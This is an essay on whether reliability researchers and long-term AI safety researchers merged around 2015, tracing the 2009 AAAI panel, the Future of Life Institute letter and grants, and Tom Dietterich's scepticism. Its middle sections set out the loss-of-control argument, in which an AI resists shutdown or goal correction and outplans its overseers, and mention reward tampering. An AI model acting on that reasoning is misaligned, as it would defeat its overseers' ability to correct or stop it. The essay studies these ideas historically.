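# Reliability Researchers Who Joined Long-Term AI Safety Efforts but Kept Their Own Framing

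## Two research traditions and the claim that they merged

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Two groups of researchers have worked on it for different reasons. Reliability researchers, mostly computer scientists and engineers, want AI systems to behave correctly despite errors, attacks and unfamiliar situations, and they judge their work by failures in actual use. Long-term AI safety researchers are motivated by the fear that people will lose control of future AI systems far more capable than humans.

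From about 2014 to 2019 the two groups met often. Established academics signed open letters, took grants and spoke at workshops that people from the long-term side organised. These academics worked in machine learning, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification) and safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward while limiting the harm it may do during or after learning). Some of them, most clearly Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, said publicly that they found the catastrophic scenario unlikely or badly framed, and continued to treat safety as an engineering problem. Whether the two fields merged in those years depends a good deal on what these academics thought they were joining.

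### What each tradition takes a failure to be

Reliability researchers are concerned with failures like the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes, before it recovered. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an abridged reprint of a December 2015 Washington Post article, pairs the episode with a comment from Boris Katz, an AI researcher at MIT. Katz said that people let machines act on rules that nobody has fully thought through, so a machine will sometimes act wrongly, "but not because it wants to kill you." Engineers can address such failures by testing under rarer conditions, adding a limit or a monitor, keeping a person able to step in, or proving that a certain error cannot occur.

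The same article opens with the best-known example from the long-term side, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone programs a machine to make paper clips. It grows more intelligent and powerful but never acquires human values, and it eventually turns everything on Earth, including people, into paper clips. The machine pursues exactly the goal it was given, without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. The disaster happens because of that goal and because nobody can stop the machine any longer.

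The two examples lead to different standards for a solution. Taylor (2016) and co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group long concerned with superintelligent AI. They wanted methods that would still work on systems "much more capable" than any that existed then, so they rejected any safeguard that depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. An engineer could reasonably certify a warehouse robot whose off-switch works because the robot has no representation of the switch. By MIRI's standard, that switch is not a solution, since a more capable successor would find out about it.

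Reliability research grew out of older branches of engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it to work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, to control theory, and to the verification of ordinary hardware and software. The long-term tradition has more unusual origins. The online *Timeline of AI safety* lists among its landmarks a 1960 article on automation by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, and a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation that later became MIRI, whose stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Much of this early activity had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that expects technology to transform human biology and society. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker,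 2015) recounts how Bostrom came out of that movement. A machine learning professor in 2010 could easily have gone a whole career without meeting anyone from the long-term tradition.

### The argument behind the long-term worry

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, as when people survive but can never again direct their own future. A market crash or reactor meltdown is not an existential risk, however many people it hurts, because societies recover from such events.

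One route to such an outcome is an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems repeatedly design more capable successors. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

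That proviso is where the loss-of-control argument begins. It has five steps:

1. People give a system an objective, and they state it imperfectly. Bostrom's illustration is a machine with the task of making people smile, which implants electrodes in their facial muscles.
2. Certain things help with almost any objective, among them staying in operation and acquiring resources. The researcher Steve Omohundro set out this point in 2008.
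3. A system that plans well will therefore act to prevent people from switching it off or rewriting its objective, since either would leave the objective unfulfilled.
4. If the system plans better than its overseers, they will fail to stop it.
5. If it also controls enough resources, they will not get a second try.

The argument does not strictly need an intelligence explosion, because systems that reached the same level over fifty years of ordinary progress would raise the same difficulty at step 4. An explosion would add speed, which matters because engineers learn from failures. Aviation became safe through decades of crashes and investigations, and a sudden jump in capability would leave no time for a similar process.

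Researchers can also accept part of the argument and reject the rest. The first step describes a nuisance familiar to anyone who has trained a reinforcement-learning agent, in which the agent finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task. A scientist can work on that problem in good faith for years, with a grant from people who fear extinction, while thinking that step 4 is fiction.

### The merger thesis

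The merger thesis is the historical claim that reliability research and long-term AI safety became one field in the second half of the 2010s. People who were there have usually made the looser claim that AI safety "went mainstream". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the open letter and grants of 2015, made a similar claim in its year-end newsletter, *2015*. In it, Conn (2015) cited the Washington Post for the view that 2015 was "the year the beneficial AI movement went mainstream". Conn added that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before FLI's January conference, but "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end of it.

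The newspaper article gives weaker support than the newsletter suggests. In The Week's version, Bostrom's concerns "have gone mainstream" in the sense that nobody can attend a technology conference without hearing about them. The article later reports that most full-time AI researchers consider the fears premature. FLI had already drawn the same distinction. After a symposium at a large machine-learning conference that December, Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars* that many researchers still were not worried, though most now agreed that it was better to consider safety sooner than later.

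Later statements are more careful. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, still distinguished near-term from long-term safety in *Deep Safety* (2018), a report on the 2017 edition of that conference, describing the first as "now mainstream" and the second as "slowly going mainstream". In 2025 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio came closer to asserting a merger when he spoke of "global convergence around the technical challenges in AI safety" (The Star, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, 2025). The research agenda he was presenting, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, explains "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which is the vocabulary of reliability research. But Bengio was claiming agreement about what work to do, not about the reasons for doing it.

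The thesis therefore comes in three strengths, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

A merger of venues means that the two groups came to share meetings and funders. Some of this certainly happened. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), records that the centre co-sponsored a reliability workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016, and explains that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". Attendance lists and grant records with little overlap would count against this version of the claim, as would evidence that reliability researchers tended to come once and not return.

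A merger of methods means that the two groups worked on the same technical problems with the same tools. Olah expressed this hope explicitly in 2016 in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced five research problems from scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and called it "essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research". Krakovna gives adversarial examples as a problem that matters to both groups. These are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. In a 2017 talk, Ian Goodfellow pointed out that they threaten self-driving cars today and would also threaten a future agent whose reward comes from a learned model, because the agent might come across inputs that the model wrongly scores as excellent. Evidence against a merger of methods would be researchers who took the funding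 but kept working on the problems they already had, or long-term researchers who dismissed the resulting techniques as useless for more capable systems.

A merger of premises means that the two groups came to hold the same beliefs about the risk. Public statements are the most direct evidence on this. One dissenter proves little in a field of thousands, but if the best-known reliability researchers who joined the effort kept rejecting the central fear behind it, there is strong reason to doubt that the two groups' beliefs merged. Opinion surveys can show whether those researchers were typical.

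Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, draw a similar three-way distinction for a different dispute, between AI safety and AI ethics. They distinguish bridges between communities, between worldviews and between problems. They use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share conferences but talk past each other, so a shared programme cannot settle whether two fields have merged.

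A definition of AI safety can settle too easily whether the two traditions merged. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On that view, the two traditions were always one field and had nothing to merge. If only work motivated by existential risk counts, they never merged. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the simple view appealing but at odds with how many safety researchers and organisations talk.

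### Two rival accounts

An alternative to the merger thesis is that AI safety mostly continues ordinary safety engineering, and that concern about existential risk is a recent and prominent addition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have made the most systematic case for this view. They searched two large scholarly indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing related literature from eleven influential works. They kept 383 papers after removing those that were not mainly about AI, did not state a need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain.

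They sorted these papers into eight types by the risk each addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on corrupted or unusual data. The next most common were lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks, and data whose distribution changes over time. The rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes papers on agents that modify themselves or tamper with their own reward, as well as the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice, and that treating existential risk as its defining concern may drive away people who do the work for other reasons. They add that they do not mean to diminish the existential concern.

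The review has limits, several of which its authors state. It is a snapshot, the labelling involved judgement, and it leaves out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where long-term researchers publish much of their thinking. Omitting the forums matters more than the authors acknowledge, because a search that includes every paper with "robust" in its abstract but skips those sites will find mostly robustness research. The review also classifies papers by problem, so a paper on adversarial attacks lands in the same category whether its author feared a hacked car or a runaway optimiser. It is therefore good evidence that reliability problems fill the peer-reviewed literature, but it provides very little evidence about the premises behind that work.

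The other possibility is that the communities stayed apart. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a distinct community that formed around effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources) and existential risk, with its own web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

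In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026), a machine-learning professor who has long feared extinction from AI, calls 2016 the start of a "respectful response" era. When colleagues at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and go back to describing their own topic. Krueger writes that a "sanitized, 'x-risk-free' version" of safety entered mainstream AI. When large language models later made alignment (getting a system to do what its designers intend) a practical problem, he recalls, the usual attitude became that the problem was real but not existential. This is one man's recollection, and he has a side in the dispute. Still, he describes the two traditions merging their methods but not their premises, even though he would have been glad to report that both had merged.

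The available figures on separation measure the divide between safety and ethics, not the one between reliability research and long-term safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Their safety category combines robustness and existential risk, so they assume the merger that this section examines. Their short history of safety begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), built on a table of 323 events, likewise starts with philosophers, in 2005, and adds mathematicians as a second origin. Anyone who starts the history there will see reliability researchers as late arrivals and will tend to count their arrival as a conversion.

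### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Reliability researchers had considered the long-term argument well before 2015. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scholarly society for AI), commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, mention Good and Vinge and include responding to concerns about the loss of human control. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It had twenty-five members, including Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. Nobody from Bostrom's institute or the organization that became MIRI was on it, so the panelists encountered the long-term argument mainly through writing. After months of discussion by email and telephone, nineteen of them met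 at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 2009.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. The group studying these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The report does not give those reasons, which makes the scepticism hard to assess. The field's slow pace was part of the background. The chairs noted that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing, and contrasted this with the urgency molecular biologists felt in 1975, when they met at Asilomar to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

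Yet the panel did recommend research, and it saw value in methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different variants were. The group on shorter-term problems asked for systems that explain their reasoning and uncertainty, smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and early work against malicious software that learns. Much of this would have fitted into a safety agenda of 2016, although the panelists rejected the premise that later funders would use to justify it.

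That July, Dietterich was one of six panelists who presented the study in public, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference. Not all of the panel's members kept their views. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for FLI's 2015 conference, that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had thought the outside warnings too alarmist. He reported that five years later the mood had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, chiefly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. He proposed provable constraints on a system's behaviour, or separate modules to monitor it as it ran, which was still close to the response proposed in 2009. Etzioni's views changed much less, if at all. He told an audience that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, according to a news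 report quoted in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018).

### Four questions to ask of each researcher

Two members of the same panel could thus diverge within a decade, and a collective statement doesn't show such differences. Testing the claim that the two traditions merged requires asking the same four questions about each person.

1. What did they join? Signatures, grants, talks and advisory posts bear on the merger of venues. They differ in weight, since a signature takes a minute and a grant commits a laboratory for years.
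2. What did they say about existential risk, and when? The date matters because a dismissal from 2009 or 2015 concerned much weaker systems than one from 2019, and because people change their minds.
3. Did their research problems change? This bears on the merger of methods, and the way to answer it is to compare what someone published before joining with what they published afterwards.
4. Did they later revise their view? A researcher who joined as a sceptic and was persuaded years later supports a different history from one who never moved.

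For many researchers the second question has no answer, because they never spoke publicly about existential risk. Their silence does not count as rejection. Someone who took an FLI grant to prove theorems about neural networks and never mentioned extinction may have thought it likely, absurd, or not their concern.

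## The 2015 open letter and the grants that followed

Many of these researchers first joined the effort by signing an open letter. The letter came out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, paid for the meeting, and 79 people took part, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

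The scientific committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua, then president of IJCAI, were also members. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists long sessions on the economy, on how and when people might build human-level AI, and on law and ethics. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a fourth session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the panel afterwards. Dietterich, then president of AAAI, sat on the law and ethics panel the next morning. The San Juan conference thus included the long-term side, which had been absent from AAAI's panel.

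### What the letter committed its signatories to

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a four-paragraph letter. It does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential", or any probabilities or dates.

The 2015 open letter began with a short, uncontroversial history of the field. It then noted a "broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily", which a sceptic could confirm from recent advances in speech recognition and image classification. It said it was important to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but did not list the pitfalls, so signatories could have different ones in mind, from unemployment to the end of humanity. Its main recommendation was more research to ensure that "increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", which it explained as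 "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

That gloss suits both traditions. A verification researcher will take it to mean that software should meet its specification and that the specification should be the right one. Someone at MIRI will recognise the first step of the loss-of-control argument, which is that objectives are hard to state correctly. The letter's only mention of the long term is a reference to AAAI's 2008–09 panel as an earlier example of concern for AI's effects on society, and that panel doubted the intelligence explosion.

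More than 70 people, including Dietterich, Horvitz, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number passed 8,600 by the end of the year and is now 11,251. Etzioni, who called worry about superintelligence a fringe argument, also signed. Since both he and Yudkowsky could sign the letter, we can infer almost nothing from a signature about what that person believed about the risk.

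Some news outlets nevertheless reported the letter as a warning of doom. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* complained about the headlines at CNET and the BBC. It quoted the letter's most ominous passage and judged even that "not ominous at all".

### The research priorities document

The document attached to the letter goes much further than the letter itself. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published it in AAAI's magazine under the letter's title and thanked Dietterich, Horvitz, Rossi and Selman, among many others, for feedback.

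"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covers short-term priorities in its first half: the economics of automation, legal and ethical questions about vehicles and weapons, and four areas of computer science research. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't still behave in unwanted ways. Security means preventing unauthorised manipulation, and control means that people can still correct a system after it starts to operate.

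The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in a verification theorem, which has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if the real world violates φ or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will keep dumping and collecting the same dirt. Its designers should have specified a clean floor. No proof can rule out a wrong ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

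The second half applies the same four headings to systems that might "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Verification becomes the problem of proving things about a system that rewrites itself, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious approach. Validity now includes an agent that manipulates its own reward signal. Security includes containers for systems that might misbehave outside them. Control covers the second and third steps of the loss-of-control argument, about acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The authors introduce these claims with "It has been argued that", attribute them to Omohundro, Bostrom and others, and recommend research on systems to which the claims would not apply.

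A sceptic could accept this half too, because it rests on an argument from insurance. Russell and his colleagues say that the probability "need not be high, merely nonnegligible" to justify a modest investment, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. To show that confident dismissals can prove badly wrong, they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

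The probability in this argument is the chance that researchers will succeed in building very general AI, not the chance that people will then lose control of it. Someone who expected human-level machines and felt sure that people would manage them could therefore agree with every step. The insurance analogy is imperfect, because a policy pays out on known terms, whereas research done in 2015 might be useless for machines built decades later on different principles. A critic who called the worry premature could reject the long-term half of the paper on that ground and still endorse the short-term half. The paper also quotes the AAAI panel's conclusions at length, so the sceptics of 2009 could find their own position in it.

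### Four signatories and their later positions

In a video made the same month as the letter, after he won an AAAI prize, Horvitz mentioned the fear that people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* contrasted this with the warnings of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, though all three had signed the letter. Yet in a 2014 white paper for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study of AI, which Russell and colleagues quote, Horvitz had asked whether superintelligent systems could escape human control and what research would help to find out. The two positions are compatible because his confidence rested partly on people doing the kind of work the letter recommended. In the video, he said he expected them to be "very proactive".

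Ju (2015) reported in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* that Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write the letter. By then he took the long-term question more seriously than his 2009 panel had. That summer he won an FLI grant. His project summary describes a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, although his technical abstract limits the claim to "a range of cognitive tasks". He proposed to use computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computing a problem requires, to estimate whether and how fast AI could become superhuman. Two years later he told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that he was excited to see "serious technical research into AI safety issues" at FLI's second conference.

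Rossi publicly welcomed FLI's grants for their "emphasis on safe AI and multidisciplinarity", which she said filled a gap in international funding. In her own project, she imagined self-driving cars, companion robots and medical systems making decisions jointly with people, and asked how to build moral principles and safety constraints into that process. She did not mention superintelligence in her comments or in describing the project, even though she had sat on the San Juan panel about human-level AI.

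Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed the letter and later became one of the most outspoken critics of long-term worries about AI. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. This is a good reply to films about vengeful robots, but it does not address the argument in the priorities document, where a system avoids shutdown because shutdown would leave its task unfinished, even if it has no survival instinct. By 2023 he was calling the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

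In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that was much more definite than the 2015 letter. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and goes on to compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Of the four, Horvitz is listed on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, and an archived copy of the list also shows Selman. LeCun did not sign, as The Decoder noted at the time. A person can sign such a statement while thinking extinction very unlikely, since governments prepare for unlikely disasters too, but it does mention extinction, which the 2015 letter did not.

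FLI has since gone further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in autumn 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, reported that it launched with signatories including scientists, celebrities, politicians and religious leaders. The statement now has more than 134,000 signatures. In March 2026 FLI added a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes replacing people and concentrating power. Someone who agreed in 2023 that reducing extinction risk deserves priority need not support a ban. It is unclear whether any of the four signed either of these later appeals, or what Rossi's position is on the 2023 statement.

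### Musk's donation and the call for proposals

Soon after the conference, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, and he agreed with them. He read the letter accurately, though the signatories had agreed only that the work was important and had not said why.

FLI's call for proposals, which now appears in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* (Future of Life Institute), was blunter than the letter. It said that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". It gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial even if AI far surpassed the abilities of existing systems. Applicants could meet this criterion by studying advanced future AI directly or by working on "near-term problems" whose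 solutions were "likely to be important first steps" towards long-term ones.

The second route opened the programme to reliability researchers, who heard about it through their own professional channels. *Making AI Robust and Beneficial*, a notice in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, quoted the clause in full. It also described FLI as "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", so an applicant who read it knew what the funder cared about.

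But in the same call, FLI said it wanted to support research that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was speculative, long-term or outside the mainstream. It warned that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the military research agency DARPA. Both agencies fund near-term work on making software dependable, so applicants proposing such work were likely to have some trouble meeting this second criterion.

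In March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that about 300 groups had applied for about $100 million in total, and that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Musk had capped this round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a funder created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought too many good proposals would fail for lack of money and added $1,186,000. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first to seek mainstream academic work on the subject.

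The process was hurried and the grants were small. Reviewers advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants considered withdrawing. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason deep learning, already the most active part of the field, had a small share of the winners. The funders and the long-term groups also knew each other well. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts and several applicants had ties to Bostrom's institute.

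FLI announced 37 winning projects on 1 July 2015. The announcement put total funding at about $7 million, the annual report put it at $7.1 million, and FLI's programme page now puts it at $6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830.

In the announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched* (Future of Life Institute), Max Tegmark, the physicist who headed FLI, said that the danger of the Terminator scenario was not that it would happen but that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", a view most sceptics could also have expressed.

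### What the winners proposed to do

Each finalist had to write a summary for laypeople, of up to 200 words, explaining the work and its importance. FLI published these summaries, which show each winner's public reason for doing the research.

The counts below are based on each project's title and lay summary, not its technical abstract. A project has a superintelligence premise if either text refers to AI that equals or exceeds people in general ability, or to AI that improves itself to that point. AI that exceeds people only at a specific task, such as chess, doesn't count. Of the remaining projects, those about law, policy, the economy, education or the moral principles a machine should follow form one group. The rest are about technical ways to make systems behave as intended, and they form the reliability group.

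| Reason stated in title or summary | Projects | Amount | Share of money | Lead investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence premise | 12 | $2,880,214 | 43% | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Fallenstein, Grace, Herd, Kumar, Russell, Salamon, Selman, Steunebrink, Weller |
| Reliability problem only | 14 | $2,337,356 | 35% | Aiken, Christiano, Dietterich, Ermon, Evans, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Platzer, Rubinstein, Veloso, Wellman, Ziebart |
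| Policy, ethics or education only | 11 | $1,487,260 | 22% | Asaro, Conitzer, Roff, Rossi, Sotala, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach, Webb, Weld, Wooldridge |

Twenty-five of the 37 projects gave a reason that did not involve superintelligence. The first group has the most money because of one award, $1.5 million for Bostrom's research centre on AI policy. Without it, the group's share falls to 27% and the reliability group's rises to 45%.

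Two of the summaries show how far apart the stated reasons could be.

| | Brian Ziebart, University of Illinois at Chicago | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Title and award | *Towards Safer Inductive Learning*, $134,247 | *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, $250,000 |
| Problem | Existing models are too confident about situations unlike those they learned from, at the very point where a person would become less sure | Powerful future systems may not act in line with human interests, and by default have reason to resist correction |
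| Proposed work | Assume the worst about new data, within the limits that past observations allow, and base predictions on that | Build toy models and mathematical foundations, for instance of an agent that lets its programmers repair its goals |
| Link to actual systems | Tests on prediction tasks | An analogy with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before spaceflight |

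Ziebart could find out within three years whether his method worked on real data, but Fallenstein had no such test. MIRI used the rocket analogy to explain why it thought Fallenstein's work was worth doing without one.

Several projects were hard to classify. Russell and Owain Evans of Oxford both proposed that machines learn what people want by observing their choices. Russell asked what would happen if AI systems came to "reason better than humans", so his project is in the first group. Evans wrote about procrastination and poor route planning, so his is in the second. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student, proposed a system that does what its human operator would have chosen if asked. His summary mentions AI becoming more capable but doesn't compare it with people. Michael Wooldridge, also of Oxford, raised superintelligence in his technical abstract but not in his lay summary.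 If Evans, Christiano and Wooldridge were all moved into the first group, the counts would be 15, 12 and 10, and a majority would still have given other reasons.

Eight computer science professors on FLI's list of prominent signatories led funded projects. Only Russell and Selman stated a premise about superintelligence. Dietterich and David Parkes of Harvard described technical problems, while Rossi, Wooldridge, Daniel Weld and Moshe Vardi wrote about ethics or the future of work. Of all the funded projects that stated the superintelligence premise, at least half came from people and organizations already focused on long-term safety, including MIRI, Bostrom's centre and a body that trained people in rationality.

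Most of the winners did not justify their projects by citing superintelligence in their public summaries, though they had an incentive to do so. FLI had asked every applicant to explain why the project was topical, and had told them that it gave priority to research that would hold up for far more capable systems. The reasons given in the summaries may differ from what the winners believed, and their full proposals, which FLI did not publish, may have said more.

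### Whether the grants changed what people worked on

If a professor could win a grant without accepting the funder's premise, perhaps he could also win it without changing his research. Researchers may have continued the same work and called it AI safety because somebody was now paying for AI safety. If so, the grants did not merge the two fields' methods, though the researchers would still have gone to the same meetings.

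In the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had grown somewhat more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway. They gave no number and named no project, because they did not want to damage anyone's reputation. Their concern arose from reading the results and was not a finding about any particular grantee. They wanted researchers to attack open problems "in AI control or reliability", so a grantee who thought the idea of extinction from AI absurd could still satisfy them by solving a new reliability problem.

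The small size of the grants makes relabelling more plausible. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which the reviewers noted was less than the cost of one graduate student, and an established laboratory does not change direction for that amount. The call also asked finalists to explain how their proposal fitted into their present research, so FLI expected some continuity. In 2015, Open Philanthropy already thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere.

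In the 2017 review, Open Philanthropy programme officer Daniel Dewey sorted many of the projects by how promising they were and whether they would have happened without the competition. He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly, and unlikely to have happened without FLI's money. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway, and some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead. The projects he identified as likely to have happened anyway therefore came largely from the long-term community and policy research, whereas the worry about relabelling is usually about academic engineers. Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth.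 He had also helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication.

Some of the benefits listed in the review are better evidence than others of whether grantees did more than relabel existing work. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but a professor who changed only the acknowledgements in his papers would have added to both totals. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford doctoral student, ran a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016. This is better evidence because the grant supported an event where other researchers could take up the subject.

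The most interesting effect was on public funding. An NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals on robust AI. Open Philanthropy thought the interest around the grants might also have contributed to a DARPA programme on explainable AI, though it had no evidence of a causal link. If the NSF funded such work itself, researchers could pursue it for years without dealing with anyone who feared extinction. This would expand reliability research but do little to spread the long-term community's beliefs.

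Judging by the review, some grants probably paid for work already under way, and others started new work. The total of $6.7 million over three years was too little to redirect a discipline. The grantees described both kinds of work. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to extend a verification tool he had already built and used on aircraft collision avoidance. Dietterich said his $200,000 would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning aspects of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated.

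## Tom Dietterich's case against a runaway intelligence explosion

Dietterich had stated his doubts publicly before he won that grant. He is one of the pioneers of machine learning, and he was president of AAAI from 2014 to 2016, when newspapers began covering the fear of superintelligent machines. Funders and journalists kept asking him about it. His answers span twelve years, so readers can see which arguments he kept and which he dropped.

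GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) is the earliest record of his case. It summarises an analyst's interview with him about the social effects of AI, without quoting him. Dietterich saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improving machines was likely, although he did not rule it out. His reason was the problem of memory. He had worked on CALO, an office assistant that DARPA paid for in the 2000s, which could learn for about a week before it filled its disks, and hardly anyone had studied how a machine should forget. Some of CALO's developers went on to build Apple's Siri, which in his view clearly posed no danger of runaway self-improvement.

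This is a weak argument. A full disk is an engineering limit, and a machine that runs out of memory can still help design a successor with more. Dietterich also doubted that companies had much reason to automate work that people already do well, but they have since spent heavily on automating programming.

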